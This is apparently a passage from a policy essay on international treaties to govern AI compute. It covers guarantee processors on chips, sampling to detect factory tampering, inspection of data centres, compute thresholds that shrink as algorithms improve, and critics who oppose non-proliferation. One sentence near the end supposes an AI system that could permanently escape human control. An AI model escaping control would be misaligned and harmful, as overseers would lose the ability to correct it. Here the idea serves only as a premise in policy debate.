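A more ambitious design encloses a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", with the AI chip. It would check the chip's instructions and data, keep a record that inspectors could trust, and block work that broke agreed rules. China would worry that a processor designed only by American engineers had a hidden flaw that let Washington turn off Chinese chips, and the United States would worry that a Chinese design might hide forbidden training.

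Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest ways for rivals to trust the same device. The rivals could publish the design and require a reason for every choice in it. Or each side could build its own guarantee processor and put both in the same device, which would lock if their outputs disagreed. Each side might also make the protective casing for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie would not let one side make the other's guarantee processor, because the maker could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

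Someone could still tamper with the devices in the factory, so Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample. If inspectors examine a share *p* of all devices and *n* of them are compromised, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10% chance with a batch of 100. This may be enough to prevent a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but it would not reliably stop someone from stealing a powerful model, which might take only one compromised device.

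Ansari argues that the devices do not have to be tamper-proof. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating this on thousands would be impractical. The devices should leave evidence of tampering for inspectors to find, as the IAEA's seals do. He considers the power to disable chips remotely a bigger political problem, because it would give chip-producing states leverage over all other states, whereas the IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors.

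A treaty could start before the new chips were ready, because inspectors can already visit data centres. Scher and colleagues would rely at first on such visits, cameras and measurements of power use. They think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Groups of fewer than 100 chips could be very difficult to find.

### What the United States and China would have to accept

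Current American rules limit what China can buy but don't restrict what American companies can train, so China would have little reason to sign a treaty on the same terms. The MIRI draft would bind both countries equally, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would give up the American lead in AI.

The draft would require China to let American inspectors into its data centres, and China might still not get the chipmaking machines it wants. The executive council would have to agree unanimously to every transfer of such equipment, even within a member country. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, but China could also block their sale to American factories, which Washington would find very hard to accept.

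The treaty would also have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China would object to Taiwan joining as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with openness about AI projects and other measures to build confidence. The United States did not follow that course in its main chip decisions of 2026. Neither the capped H200 sales nor the rule on remote access came with a request that China limit its own AI development.

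Buyers would also want a stronger promise of lasting access than Article IV of the NPT gives. Otherwise a country that passed new laws and admitted inspectors could still lose its supply after an American election. Belfield's agreement would reduce this risk if suppliers had to accept the agency's finding that a country had complied. But he describes only permission to buy, and the MIRI draft gives members a "presumption of approval", which is weaker than a right. A firmer promise might oblige suppliers to sell unless the agency found a violation. Washington would then have to give up much of BIS's current discretion.

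Training limits would need frequent revision because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴/3⁴ four years later, or about 1.2 × 10²², barely above the level at which monitoring begins. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep without inspection could then train it in about nine days instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation.

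A compute threshold may have to rise or fall, depending on its purpose. Belfield wants regulators to concentrate on the few most powerful models, so his threshold would rise as companies used more computing power. A treaty that bans a fixed level of capability has to lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that would revise the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation.

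Countries could find it difficult to agree on each reduction, because the limit would affect some countries' companies more than others. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, so either the United States or China could prevent it from lasting longer. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, so that limits need to be lowered less often. Scher and colleagues regret the ban but consider it necessary. The ban would make the treaty far more intrusive than export controls, because governments would have to watch what researchers work on as well as where chips go.

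### Is non-proliferation the wrong strategy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to try to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, no matter who has consented to the restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that states can easily afford to train them. As costs fall, enforcement would have to reach more people and become harsher.

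They also argue that restrictions make society more fragile. If most applications depend on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them exposes all its users. If a restricted model leaks, a government that relied on keeping it secret has no other defence. Fewer researchers could study the most powerful models for safety problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society to withstand attacks. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials and equipment even with AI's help, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Hospitals and power companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. These measures would still help if a dangerous model spread.

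*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls chip export controls a "modest intervention" and accepts that countries often restrict sensitive goods to protect a lead. But it argues that the controls cannot keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long, because developers release models that anyone can download and modify. It estimates that these models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. A breakthrough that made training cheap could also defeat the strategy.

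The point about downloadable models is strongest against plans to keep AI from terrorists, who may need only one capable model. It is weaker against controls on China's computing power, because running a free model for millions of users still requires chips. The essay goes too far in claiming that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Advanced chips are such a bottleneck for the largest training runs, though a less lasting one if efficiency keeps improving.

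The best reply from supporters of non-proliferation is that some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to prevent. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might get better tools before hospitals and power companies had fixed their systems. A delay of a few months would then be valuable if defenders used it well, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access to new models could help them do so.

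Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Scher and colleagues mainly about how dangerous AI will become. A worldwide ban on large training runs would be hard to justify if AI remains a tool whose failures people can survive, but preparing to recover from failures would not be enough if one system could permanently escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that non-proliferation might be necessary if superintelligence were coming. Governments could strengthen their defences and negotiate a treaty at the same time, but the two approaches conflict over downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them to increase competition and help defenders. The MIRI draft would ban the training of new ones above its limit, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.
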